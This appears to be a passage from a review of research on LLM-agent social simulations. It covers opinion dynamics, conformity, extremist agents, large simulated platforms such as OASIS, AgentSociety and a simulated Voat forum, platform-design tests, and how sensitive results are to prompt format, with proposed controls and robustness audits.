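An agent that moves to the model's default gives the same answer whatever its neighbour thinks, so the default adds nothing to the slope. The gain corresponds to the susceptibility $\gamma$ in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. It was 0.43 for DeepSeek, 0.28 for Qwen, 0.25 for Gemini, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude, and rewording the prompt hardly changed it. In a check on DeepSeek and Claude, an impersonal number moved the agents about as much as a neighbour's opinion did. The gain therefore measures how far an agent adjusts to a number in its prompt, and this adjustment may not be specifically social.

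To find the default's effect on a group, Yang adds a pull of strength $\eta$ towards the model's default answer $p$:

$$x_i(t+1) = \gamma \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + (1-\gamma-\eta)\, x_i(0) + \eta\, p$$

Assume that the weights are balanced, so that averaging alone leaves the group's mean where it is. Once opinions have settled at a mean of $m^*$, having started at $m_0$, the formula gives $m^* = \gamma m^* + (1-\gamma-\eta)m_0 + \eta p$, and therefore

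$$m^* = (1-\kappa)\,m_0 + \kappa\, p, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

In Yang's plot of final against initial averages, described earlier, the slope is therefore $1-\kappa$. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude's slope was −0.07, so $\kappa$ was about 1. Claude put its agreement at about 2 when asked alone. The groups started at 48 on average, so the formula predicts a shift of about −46 points, and the measured shift was −46.2.

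| Claim | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (debatable) | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

The table gives the average shift in points. On nuclear power and three other debatable issues, the groups ended close to their starting averages. Groups moved to the model's default view only on settled facts, and not with every model. For example, groups of Gemini agents that started out half convinced that the Earth is flat stayed that way.

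These defaults lie near 0, so the answers might just have piled up at the end of the scale. To test this, Yang also used facts with higher answers, such as the share of the Earth's surface covered by water (71 per cent). Qwen groups ended near 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, which a pile-up at 0 can't explain. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting averages.

Yang concludes that Chuang and colleagues mixed up two processes, averaging on debatable claims and a pull to the default on settled facts. Chuang's group used only topics with a known answer, so they could hardly have seen the averaging. However, a slope of 1 in Yang's test means only that the default had no effect on the average. A group whose agents never changed their opinions would have a slope of 1 too, so evidence of influence also requires opinions to draw closer together.

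The one-to-one gain also fails to predict what happens in a group. In discussions among six agents writing ordinary text, Claude and GPT-5.5, the two models with the lowest gains, nearly reached agreement. DeepSeek, with the highest gain, stayed divided, as did Gemini and Qwen. How far an agent moved after reading written opinions from a whole group was a better predictor. Across sixteen models, this had a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread of opinions. The groups had only six to ten members, but the result suggests that a society of agents may not behave as those agents do in pairs.

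### How well the classical models fit

Probine and colleagues fitted the classical models to networks of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. The agents ran on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. Adding a pull towards one shared opinion to the classical models cut the error in predicting the group's average by up to 88 per cent. Attachment to first opinions hardly mattered, with a weight of at most 0.04, even though the prompt restated each agent's initial opinion every time the agent posted. In several cases a formula with no social influence predicted best. The shared pull may partly reflect the prompts or the way the software scored the posts, not only the language model's bias.

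He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*. Five agents spent 20 rounds discussing a question on which a model should have no firm view, "What kind of person is Noah?" With most of the five models tested, opinions followed the Friedkin–Johnsen formula fairly closely, with an average susceptibility between 0.82 and 0.98. This fits Yang's finding that agents average their opinions when the model has no strong default. But they prompted the agents to "combine others' messages with your previous opinions", which is close to telling them to average.

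Averaging one another's opinions can't explain all the changes in LLM agents' opinions. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms and revise their probabilities over five rounds. In one run with Llama 3.1, the probability of the correct disease, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, which was higher than any agent's starting probability. In 77 per cent of Llama's runs, an agent's probability for the correct disease exceeded the group's highest starting probability by more than 0.10. The figure was about 25 per cent for Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

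It can be reasonable for opinions to move beyond their starting range. Two doctors who have each found different evidence for COVID should both become more confident when they share it. But these agents had all read the same symptoms and ran on the same model, so agreement gave them little new evidence. Pokharel and Dantu attribute the rise to a "hidden anchor", an opinion within the model that keeps pulling the agent towards it whatever its neighbours say. When they fitted an anchor to some runs and used it to predict new ones, it did clearly better than the classical models only for Llama, which was also the least accurate at diagnosis.

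### Conformity and the pull towards consensus

Conformity means adopting an answer because others hold it. To measure it, researchers need to know how often an agent would have changed its answer anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five GPT-4o agents and kept the 1,040 on which they disagreed. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions. The agents changed their answers 37 per cent of the time when only asked to reconsider, 47 per cent when they saw the others' answers, and 51 per cent when they also saw the others' reasoning.

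Hao and colleagues counted an agent as conforming only if it kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. Of the agents that kept their answer alone, 29 per cent conformed. Without the requirement that agents first keep their answer alone, a researcher might have reported a conformity rate of 47 per cent. Even 29 per cent may be too high, because an agent that keeps its answer once might still change it by chance the next time. The rate of change without contact with other agents also ranges from 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus.

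Conforming did not reliably make the answers worse. Of the 960 switches that met the strict definition, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another.

Other experiments have found that agents seek agreement without being told to. He, Zhang and colleagues cite work by Pedro Cisneros-Velarde in which agents deciding how to allocate funding were biased towards consensus and caution. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports 362 debates between agents running on a small Llama model. The agents' final positions had an average similarity of 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven. But this score compares the meaning of texts, and a text supporting a plan can score as very similar to one opposing it because both are about the same plan.

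Instruction tuning may contribute to the agreement. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emulate or Estimate?* that, even without discussion, tuned models give more uniform survey answers than base models.

### Extreme members

In the DeGroot model, a single person who never changes their opinion eventually brings everyone in a connected group to share it. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies such people using a framework called EXAM, which places extremists in a network of 104 agents, each with about six neighbours. The extremists are prompted to hold their answers at 1 or 7 on a seven-point scale and to recruit others. Ordinary agents have their own personas and keep a diary of their beliefs.

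In an election scenario with five extremists, the population's average moved towards the extremists' answers by 2.8 to 2.9 points with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it moved 2.5 points in the first round but then fell back, ending 0.9 points from its starting point. In a financial crisis scenario run on DeepSeek, the number of extremists made almost no difference. The ordinary agents moved 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten.

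Surprisingly, a single extremist has as much effect as ten. If agents averaged their own ratings with their neighbours', each of the extremist's six neighbours would move a seventh of the way towards it in a round. One extremist could then shift the ordinary agents' average by only about 0.14 points in five rounds. One possible explanation is that EXAM also passes the extremist's message on from agent to agent, so a single source can reach most of the network. Another is that the extremists cause little of the shift. Chen and colleagues compared the final opinions with a survey taken before any interaction, so agents that grew more alarmed just by reading and writing about a banking crisis would produce the same result. A full run without extremists would show how much of the shift they cause.

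Chen and colleagues did include such a run in a fourth scenario, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Five players who always defected lowered GPT-5.5's cooperation rate from 95 to 83 per cent. The defectors' own moves account for about 5 of those 12 points.

### Feeds, shared wording and silence

Usman and Williamson (2026) used proper control groups in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*. Twelve agents posted about platform policy questions, such as whether to label AI-generated content, and voted on one another's posts for six rounds. The study covered 448 runs with seven open models, and they fixed their hypotheses in advance.

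In one comparison, some agents saw a feed of the others' most-liked posts and some saw only the topic. The feed made the final posts more alike in wording, by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This effect appeared in the main group of four models and in a separate group of three larger ones. More similar wording doesn't show that the agents agreed more, since opponents in a debate also pick up each other's terms. The comparison also can't separate the effect of ranking posts by likes from the effect of seeing posts at all.

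The other comparison tested whether a campaign is more persuasive when it seems to come from several accounts. From the second round on, every agent saw one hostile post per round, from either a single account or one of four accounts making the same argument. On a scale from −3 to +3, the four accounts moved opinions 0.06 points more than the single account in the main group and 0.04 points less in the larger models. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment held reach constant, so real campaigns may still gain from using many accounts, which can reach more people.

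In a spiral of silence, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes the minority look smaller and silences more of its members. An experiment that makes every agent post in every round can't show this. Usman and Williamson's nearest result is about agents that changed sides. With the feed, the share of agents on a given side that were still there at the end fell by 4 percentage points in the main group, but it did not clearly fall in the larger models. To test for silence, researchers would have to let agents skip their turn and also ask them privately what they think.

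### Comparison with people

The closest comparison with people comes from *DEBATE*, in which Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 discussions among groups of four Americans. The 107 topics included euthanasia and astrology. Each participant privately rated a statement on a six-point scale before and after three four-minute chats, one with each other member of the group. Before each chat, they wrote a short public post. The researchers then built an agent for each participant from their demographics, initial opinion, reasons and first post, and had the agents continue the discussion.

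The groups of agents converged much more strongly than the human groups, and the agents were too sensitive to what others thought. Fine-tuning three small models on the human conversations brought convergence closer to the human level, including on topics not in the training data. Even then, individual agents didn't change their opinions quite as people did.

Groups that mix agents and people show a similar difference. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a study in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 agents anonymously joined people in discussions of topics such as climate-friendly diets. The agents changed their opinions more often than the people did and were less persuasive. People were six times more likely to influence one another.

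The evidence on backlash is harder to interpret. When Yang gave an agent with a strong opinion a hostile neighbour, agents from all five models moved towards the neighbour or stayed put. Two opposed communities drew together by default, and stayed apart only when the prompt included confirmation bias. But psychologists disagree about how often people show backlash, so its absence isn't necessarily an error. Researchers could use the DEBATE recordings to count how many participants moved away from their partners and compare that with the agents.

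DEBATE can't show how long a change of opinion lasts, because participants gave their final rating straight after the last conversation. Some may have returned to their old opinion by the next day. If so, a simulation that treats each change as permanent would overstate the lasting effect of a discussion, even if it reproduced the immediate effect accurately.

### A changed statement and a changed disposition

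A person who really comes to oppose closing the high street will probably still say so a week later when asked in different words, and may sign a petition against it. A transcript in which an agent says "you've convinced me" is much weaker evidence of a changed opinion. The model's weights don't change during a simulation, so only the agent's memory and the rest of its prompt can change. The agent's disposition has changed only if these lead it to answer and act differently in new situations.

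An agent might announce a change of mind for other reasons. It may be polite, like Isabella in Smallville, who rarely turned down a suggestion. It may also be continuing a pattern, since the most plausible continuation of five posts in favour of a plan is often a sixth. A change can also be temporary. If Chen and colleagues had stopped after one round, they would have reported that extremists swayed Claude almost as much as the other models. Some agents may not have had a settled opinion in the first place, since GPT-4o changed more than a third of its answers on those disputed questions when it merely reconsidered them.

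Even an agent's stated opinion can be hard to score. In a pilot study, Usman and Williamson had two LLM judges label the agents' positions, and the judges agreed on only 44 per cent of the labels. The judges also disagreed about which way an intervention had moved opinions. A keyword search missed paraphrases, and a measure of semantic similarity confused supporting a claim with rebutting it.

### Controls for a study of opinion change

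Before reporting that agents changed one another's opinions, a study needs several controls:

- Some agents should answer the same questions just as often without any contact. Others should read irrelevant messages of the same length, in case any extra text changes their answers.
- Groups should start from different averages, and the study should report both where the average ends and whether opinions draw closer together.
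- The topics should include settled facts, debatable issues and invented questions on which the model has no default.
- The prompts shouldn't tell agents to combine opinions, seek agreement or resist evidence, unless the study is testing that instruction.
- If the study credits a particular group or feed with the change, it needs a full run without it. Comparisons between sources should keep the number of messages equal.
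- The software should ask for opinions privately and in new words, and give agents a choice that depends on the opinion, such as how to vote or what to buy. People should check a sample of the scores.
- It should ask again after the agent has spent time on other things, with the original conversation no longer in the prompt but the agent's usual memory in place.
- If the study is about people, a human group should go through the same procedure, including the later questions.

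## Do large simulated populations reproduce patterns seen in real ones?

Simulations with hundreds or thousands of agents can match some totals and trends from real populations, such as how many people post on a forum in a month or how travel falls during a hurricane. They are worse at reproducing who does most of the posting, who talks to whom and where hostility appears. Researchers already knew most of the patterns that were matched, or had built them into the simulation, so there is little evidence yet that a large simulation can predict anything new.

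### How a simulator reaches a million agents

Simulating twenty-five agents for two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars, so a larger population needs cheaper agents. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator of X and Reddit that supports up to a million agents. A database stores the users, posts and follows. Every three simulated minutes, the simulator activates some of the agents, based on how likely each one is to be online at that hour. A recommender picks a few posts for each active agent, and a small open model, Llama 3 8B, chooses what the agent does from up to 21 actions, such as liking, commenting or doing nothing.

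The recommender saves computing, because no agent has to read everything, but it also shapes the results. On the simulated X, it combines popular posts from accounts the agent follows with posts by strangers that match the agent's interests. On the simulated Reddit, it ranks posts by a "hot score" that Reddit once published:

$$h = \log_{10}\big(\max(|u-d|,\,1)\big) + \operatorname{sign}(u-d)\,\frac{t-t_0}{45000}$$

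Here $u$ and $d$ are the numbers of likes and dislikes, $t$ is the time of posting in seconds, and $t_0$ is a fixed date in 2005. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with ten times the net likes of another ranks equally if it was posted 12.5 hours earlier.

The million-agent run took up to a week on 24 high-end graphics processors and covered 60 steps, or three simulated hours. Each ordinary agent had a 1 per cent chance of becoming active at each step. If the draws were independent, the chance that an agent never became active is $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$, so more than half of the million would have done nothing. Most of the users were also generated by drawing age, personality and profession independently, even though profession depends partly on age.

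Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSociety*, put more into each agent and stopped at about 10,000. Their agents have emotions, needs, jobs, budgets and a memory of events, and they live in a simulated city with roads and shops. To save on calls to the language model, a formula makes some of the decisions. When an agent wants a café, the model settles on the type of place and how far the agent will go, and the software then picks café $j$ from the agent's position $i$ with probability

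$$P_{ij} = \frac{S_j / D_{ij}^{\beta}}{\sum_k S_k / D_{ik}^{\beta}},$$

where $S$ is a place's attractiveness, $D$ its distance and $\beta$ the strength of the preference for nearby places. With $\beta = 2$ and two equally attractive cafés, 1 km and 2 km away, the agent goes to the nearer one 80 per cent of the time. Geographers used this "gravity model" long before LLMs, so realistic travel distances in AgentSociety are partly the formula's achievement.

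Piao and colleagues report 5 million interactions, about 492 per agent per day. Of those 492, about 466 are requests for information from the city software and only 9 are messages to other agents. All the messages are sent online because agents can't yet talk face to face. Where the paper gives a number, the social experiments used far fewer than 10,000 agents: 1,000 for a hurricane, "hundreds" for the spread of inflammatory messages and 200 for a study of green travel in Beijing.

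### What OASIS and AgentSociety reproduced

The most detailed comparison for OASIS uses 198 real cases of a post spreading on Twitter (now X), each involving 100 to 700 users. Yang and colleagues gave the agents those users' profiles, earlier posts, connections and hours of activity, then released the original post. The simulated spread differed from the real one by about 30 per cent on average. The simulation did not consistently overestimate or underestimate the number of people reached or the greatest breadth of the spread, but its chains of reposts were too short. Since the agents started with the real network, the comparison tests whether they pass a post along known connections at a realistic rate. It would be useful to compare them with a simple rule in which every follower reposts with a fixed probability, which might do as well.

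OASIS tested herding by repeating a 2013 experiment in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen comments on a real website an initial like or dislike. The simulation used 3,600 agents and about 117,000 Reddit comments. After an initial like, agents and people behaved similarly. After an initial dislike, people tended to offset it with likes, while agents added dislikes or gave fewer likes. Yang and colleagues conclude that people think more critically than agents, but the feed may also have contributed. In the hot score used to rank comments, a single net dislike makes the time term negative, which puts a comment below all those with no votes. If agents saw only the top-ranked comments, few of them had a chance to like a disliked one.

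The evidence on polarisation is weaker, because neither OASIS nor AgentSociety compared its result with human data. In OASIS, 196 agents with cautious views discussed whether a writer should risk everything on a great novel, and GPT-4o-mini judged that their advice became more cautious over time. In AgentSociety, 39 per cent of agents became more extreme when they discussed gun control freely, compared with 52 per cent when they received only messages that agreed with them. When they received only opposing messages, 89 per cent became more moderate and the other 11 per cent changed sides. By contrast, Christopher Bail and colleagues found in a 2018 field experiment with real people that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

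AgentSociety's other tests used real events. Piao and colleagues gave every agent $1,000 a month, as a trial in Texas had done with people. The agents spent more and scored lower on a depression questionnaire, and Piao and colleagues count this as validation because the trial had similar effects. However, they compare only the direction of the two effects, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

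In a better test, a thousand agents in Columbia, South Carolina, received weather updates for the nine days around Hurricane Dorian in 2019. The share of agents who travelled fell from 70–90 per cent to about 30 per cent, then recovered. The daily number of trips roughly followed location data from the company SafeGraph, with the largest gaps at the storm's peak. However, Piao and colleagues normalised both curves, so the comparison tests when trips fell and rose but not how many there were. Almost any model in which people stay at home during a hurricane would produce a similar curve.

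In all of these tests, the simulation reproduces a result that was already known. That is a reasonable first check, but the researchers could see the result while they built the simulation, so it doesn't show that the simulation could predict one they hadn't seen.

These studies also do not show that larger simulated populations are more accurate. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of agents from 196 to 10,196 and then 100,196, an automated assessment rated the agents' advice as more helpful. However, the test did not compare the agents with people, and real social media users are not known to become more helpful as a site grows.

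### A simulated forum against a real one

The most thorough comparison with a real community used a much smaller simulation. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated the technology forum of Voat, a Reddit-like site that closed in 2020. They ran the simulation thirty times in response to complaints about single runs and subjective judgement, like those in the Larooij and Törnberg review.

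The simulated forum worked as follows:

1. The researchers set the number of users, the daily turnover and the rates of posting and commenting with the help of ten 30-day samples from the real forum. They also supplied 1,000 links that its users had shared.
2. Each agent had an age, an education, a few technological interests and one of four right-of-centre political leanings, to suit Voat's users. One agent in twenty was meant to be moderately toxic.
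3. When the software activated an agent, it offered two randomly chosen actions, such as commenting and searching, or the option to do nothing. The agent could take between one and ten actions before its turn ended.
4. The agents had no memory of their own. When an agent replied in a thread, its prompt contained at most three earlier items.

Tomašević and colleagues used an "uncensored" version of Mistral 24B because models with ordinary safety training write too politely for a quarrelsome forum. They compared the thirty simulated months with a separate set of thirty real 30-day periods, and counted a measure as matching if the 99 per cent confidence intervals of the two averages overlapped. A trained classifier scored the toxicity of both sets of posts from 0 to 1.

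| Average per 30 days | Simulated | Real | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 | Yes |
| Active users per day | 37.3 | 32.7 | Yes |
| New threads | 593 | 569 | Yes |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | No |
| Posts and comments per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 | No |
| Toxicity, all items | 0.143 | 0.119 | No |
| Toxicity, opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 | No |
| Users in the largest connected group | 406 | 414 | Yes |
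| Share of that group in its dense core | 19.6% | 5.1% | No |

The first three matches are the least surprising, since the researchers had set the population and activity rates from the same forum. Overlapping intervals are also a lenient standard. The interval for real threads runs from 495 to 642, so the simulated average could have been well off and still matched. The simulated interval runs only from 577 to 610. With thirty months in each set, the real forum therefore varied about four and a half times as much from month to month. Real communities have busy and quiet periods, whereas the simulation started every month with the same settings.

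Activity was also spread too evenly across the simulated forum. In a typical month on the real forum, the most active 1 per cent of users, or about six people, started 30 per cent of the threads, compared with 5 per cent in the simulation. The real forum had a small core of well-connected users, while the simulated core was almost four times as large and more loosely connected. Pairs of users interacted repeatedly in 5.9 per cent of simulated connections, compared with 8.7 per cent of real ones. Tomašević and colleagues attribute this partly to the limit on actions and the lack of memory. Agents can't return to arguments they don't remember, and being limited to ten actions at a time keeps any one agent from dominating the forum.

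Toxicity was distributed differently in the simulated threads than in the real ones. On Voat, people opened threads fairly civilly and became hostile in the comments. The agents' opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as the real ones, but their comments were about 15 per cent less toxic. Overall, the agents were only modestly more toxic, so a researcher who checked only the average might have tested moderation rules on a simulation with too much toxicity in opening posts and too little in comments. In a shorter set of runs, neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47 per cent, so much of it came from how the researchers had described the agents.

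Of the topics in the simulation, 99.6 per cent resembled a topic on Voat, but the agents' listed interests and the supplied links had largely determined what they would discuss. The figure also does not measure how many of Voat's topics appeared in the simulation. The average simulation had 24 topics and the much larger Voat sample had 140, so the agents could have missed most of the forum's topics and still scored nearly 100 per cent.

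### Testing changes to a platform

Companies rarely let outsiders experiment on their platforms. Grüning, Kamin and colleagues (2025), in *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, say this lack of access hinders realistic research on better designs. A simulated platform lets anyone change the feed and observe the effect. In an early simulation, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, found that conversation became more constructive and less toxic when the feed promoted posts liked by users with opposing politics.

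Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested six changes to a simulated platform with 500 agents. GPT-4o-mini played the agents, using personas drawn from respondents to a large American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody. Its timeline had five posts from accounts it followed and five from strangers, for which the software favoured posts that others had reposted.

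Before any changes, the platform developed three familiar problems. The first was political separation. The E–I index is $(E-I)/(E+I)$, where $E$ is the number of follows between political groups and $I$ the number within them. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, which means that 92 per cent of follows stayed within a group. The second was unequal attention, with 10 per cent of posts receiving 90 per cent of reposts. The third was that more partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers. The correlation was almost zero in one of the five runs.

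| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
| Strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | Attention much more equal; partisan users gain influence |
| Less-reposted posts favoured | 132 | Attention somewhat more equal |
| More posts from the other side | 188 | Very little |
| Empathetic and reasoned posts favoured | 168 | Partisan users lose influence; slightly less separation; attention slightly less equal overall |
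| Repost and follower counts hidden | 190 | Agents follow and repost more |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | Very little |

The change that most reduced political separation still left 87 per cent of follows between users in the same group. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from the basic structure of social media, in which people repost what provokes them and those reposts determine whom others discover and follow. They argue that this can happen without recommendation algorithms.

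Larooij and Törnberg's own results support this for political separation, which persisted when the feed was chronological, but not for inequality. Half of every original timeline came from a simple recommendation algorithm that favoured popular posts. Removing that algorithm reduced the most-followed user's follower count by almost three quarters.

The separation may also come from the model's tendency to exaggerate stereotypes, since an agent described as a Republican may follow other Republicans more strictly than a real Republican would. Two other models produced the same general pattern on the base platform, but they may exaggerate stereotypes too. Larooij and Törnberg treat the effects of their changes as upper limits because they made each change more extreme than a company would. The effects are upper limits only if people respond no more strongly than the agents do. If real users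 are less partisan than the agents, showing them the other side's posts could have a larger effect than it did in the simulation.

The study is most useful as a source of hypotheses. It gives a specific reason to suspect that a chronological feed would spread attention more evenly while helping partisan users. Someone with access to a platform could test this. Larooij and Törnberg also call their findings a starting point. They compared the base platform only with the general patterns of social media, not with measurements from a particular site.

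### Networks whose members are AI agents

The activity on Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, is real in the sense that nobody set it up to represent a human forum. Based on the totals given earlier, each active agent averaged roughly 22 posts and 100 comments over eight months. Moltbook had almost five comments per post, compared with 1.3 on Voat's technology forum. This doesn't show that agents are more talkative than people, since Moltbook is a whole site rather than a single forum, and busy human forums also get many comments per post. A fair comparison would need human forums of similar size and age, and the measures Tomašević and colleagues used, such as how often the same pair talks again and how much the top 1 per cent contributes.

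It is also unclear how far people steer the agents. An owner could dictate a post word for word, suggest a subject, or write the agent's description and then leave it alone. Even the description can matter a great deal, as the neutral personas in the Voat simulation showed. To estimate the effect of steering, researchers could ask a sample of owners to share their agents' instructions and logs, then compare posts that followed a human message with those that didn't. They could also run copies of the same agents on a closed version of the site where owners can't intervene. Without such data, a striking post on Moltbook is weak evidence of what agents do by themselves.

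### What would be a fair test

Anthis and colleagues advise researchers to publish predictions before the human data come in. A fair test would do this for a whole community. For a forum, researchers could set up the simulation with data up to a certain date and forecast the following months, or use data from some communities to forecast others. They should also state beforehand how large an error they would accept.

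The forecasts should also compete with a simple alternative, such as assuming that next month will be like the last one, or a program that picks actions at random at the same average rates. Downes and colleagues include comparisons with people and with methods that use no LLM among the things that every simulation study should report. If $E_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulation's error and $E_{\text{simple}}$ is the error of the simple method, a convenient score is

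$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{sim}}}{E_{\text{simple}}}.$$

Suppose the most active 1 per cent of users start 30 per cent of a forum's threads one month and 34 per cent the next. Assuming no change gives an error of 4 points. A simulation that forecast 33 per cent would have a skill of 0.75, while one that forecast 5 per cent, like the simulated Voat, would score −6.25. The number of users and posts should count for little, because the builders set those. The test should focus on what the agents' interactions produce, including how concentrated activity is, repeated exchanges, where toxic posts appear and how much the results vary from month to month.

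A simulation meant to guide policy or design has to forecast the effect of a change. The best benchmark would be a new randomised experiment on a real platform, in which some users get a new feed and others keep the old one. The platform would give researchers anonymised data from before the change and withhold the outcome until they had submitted their forecasts. They should submit separate forecasts from simulations with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agents, since the larger populations are worth simulating only if they reduce the error.

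## Do the findings survive changes of wording, model and design?

Many findings don't survive such changes. Researchers have greatly weakened or reversed results by reformatting a persona, deleting one sentence of a prompt or switching models, although a few results have held up. Every simulation involves dozens of such choices, so testing a single version can't show whether a result comes from the agents' interaction or from a seemingly minor detail of the setup.

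### One persona in three formats

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues tested the effect of a persona's formatting in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. The persona described a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff. Ye and colleagues wrote this description as a short paragraph, a bullet list and a two-column table, and ran each version 30 times with everything else unchanged.

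When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. Whether a researcher reported that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate would therefore have depended on whether they wrote the prompt in prose or bullet points.

In October, the same team published a larger study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 98.2 per cent with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the bullet list. They also found a small effect in DeepSeek, where the largest gap between any two of the three formats was 7.7 points.

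The personas differ slightly in wording as well as layout. The paragraph begins "You are a strategic participant", while the first bullet is an imperative, "Maximize your long-term payoff". GPT-5.2 may have responded partly to the imperative. The result is still almost as worrying, because few researchers would hesitate to make either change.

Interaction made agents more sensitive to the prompt's format in three of the four models, and slightly less sensitive in DeepSeek. Ye and colleagues also had single agents play against four scripted opponents, such as one that always cooperates. Against these, switching from the paragraph to the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 when two agents played each other. A likely reason is that another agent may retaliate against a defection, after which both keep defecting. Testing agents one at a time can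 therefore mislead researchers about how sensitive a group will be.

Other changes mattered less. Describing the same payoffs in moral terms, as a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other player, raised cooperation. In the October study, the largest gap in GPT-5.2's cooperation between any two descriptions of the game was 19 points. Changing the format of the agents' memory, by presenting past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points.

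### When sensitivity is a fault

The second case in the May paper is a simulated social network on which 100 agents discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each agent has a fixed opinion, so the simulation can show who interacts with whom but not whether anyone changes their mind. In each of 15 rounds, about 30 per cent of the agents become active. An active agent sees up to five recent posts from its direct neighbours and can post, repost, reply or do nothing.

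Ye and colleagues measured clustering by assortativity, which is above 0 when agents interact with their own side more than they would at random, and 1 when they interact only with their own side. They compared three starting networks, in which like-minded agents were connected slightly, moderately or somewhat more often than chance. The final assortativity was 0.14, 0.25 and 0.29 respectively. Interactions between agents on the same side made up 46 per cent of the total in the first network and 54 per cent in each of the other two.

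Real people's conversations also depend on whom they know, so this sensitivity isn't a fault. It does limit the claim, though, to networks where like-minded people are already connected to some extent. But nothing in a real society corresponds to writing a person's character in bullet points, so a result that depends on formatting doesn't describe the society.

Format did matter in the October study. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the personas from bullet points into prose, the GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7 per cent of the time but the same target only 55 per cent. They replied to the other side more often, and assortativity fell by 0.19. Rewriting the personas should have had no effect, yet this drop was larger than the difference of 0.15 between the most and least clustered starting networks in May, where a large effect was expected.

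The two studies also found different effects for some of the settings. In May, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five increased clustering, while changing how often agents became active made no significant difference. In October, changing how often agents became active made a significant difference, but feed size didn't. Ye and colleagues warn that a null result in one audit doesn't prove robustness, and their own results support that warning.

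Whether a finding should hold across wordings, models and designs depends on what it is meant to show. If researchers want to learn about voters, a result that changes with the model is unreliable. If they want to know how AI agents behave, the model is part of what they are studying. Even the prompt format may be part of it, provided that agents in actual use are given similar prompts.

### Matching the audit to the claim

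Ye and colleagues organise the choices into a checklist called TRAILS. Eight of its categories concern the simulation itself: the model, the agents' characteristics, their beliefs and reasoning, their memory, the rules of interaction, any intervention, the environment, and the population. The other five concern how the prompt presents the same content: its format, the order of instructions, the wording, the presentation of past events, and the order of interactions.

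An audit has five steps:

1. State the claim and what would count as preserving it.
2. List the choices that might affect it, and decide for each whether it should matter.
3. Fix the alternatives, models, number of runs and acceptable variation before looking at any results.
4. Report how much each change altered the result, with its uncertainty.
5. Classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

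Without the third step, a researcher who found that the result depends on some setting could excuse this by deciding that the setting was meant to matter all along.

Stronger claims need more thorough robustness checks. If a simulation only suggests a hypothesis, researchers need only show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. To support a claim about why something happens, they also need to vary the agents, their memory, the interaction rules and the environment. Claims that could guide policy need the most checking, especially in areas such as public health. Open-ended simulations also need more checks than games with fixed payoffs, because more of their details could affect the result.

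One objection is that every empirical method is sensitive to its details. Ye and colleagues agree, but point out that other fields have routine checks for this, and that LLM simulations need their own because they depend so heavily on text. A more serious objection is that agents aren't people, so even a perfectly robust simulation is no evidence about human society. Ye and colleagues accept that such evidence is weaker than a study of people, but think a result that survives many changes deserves more weight than one that doesn't. However, an error that all the models share would survive every audit, so for claims about people the extra weight is small unless somebody has also compared the agents with people.

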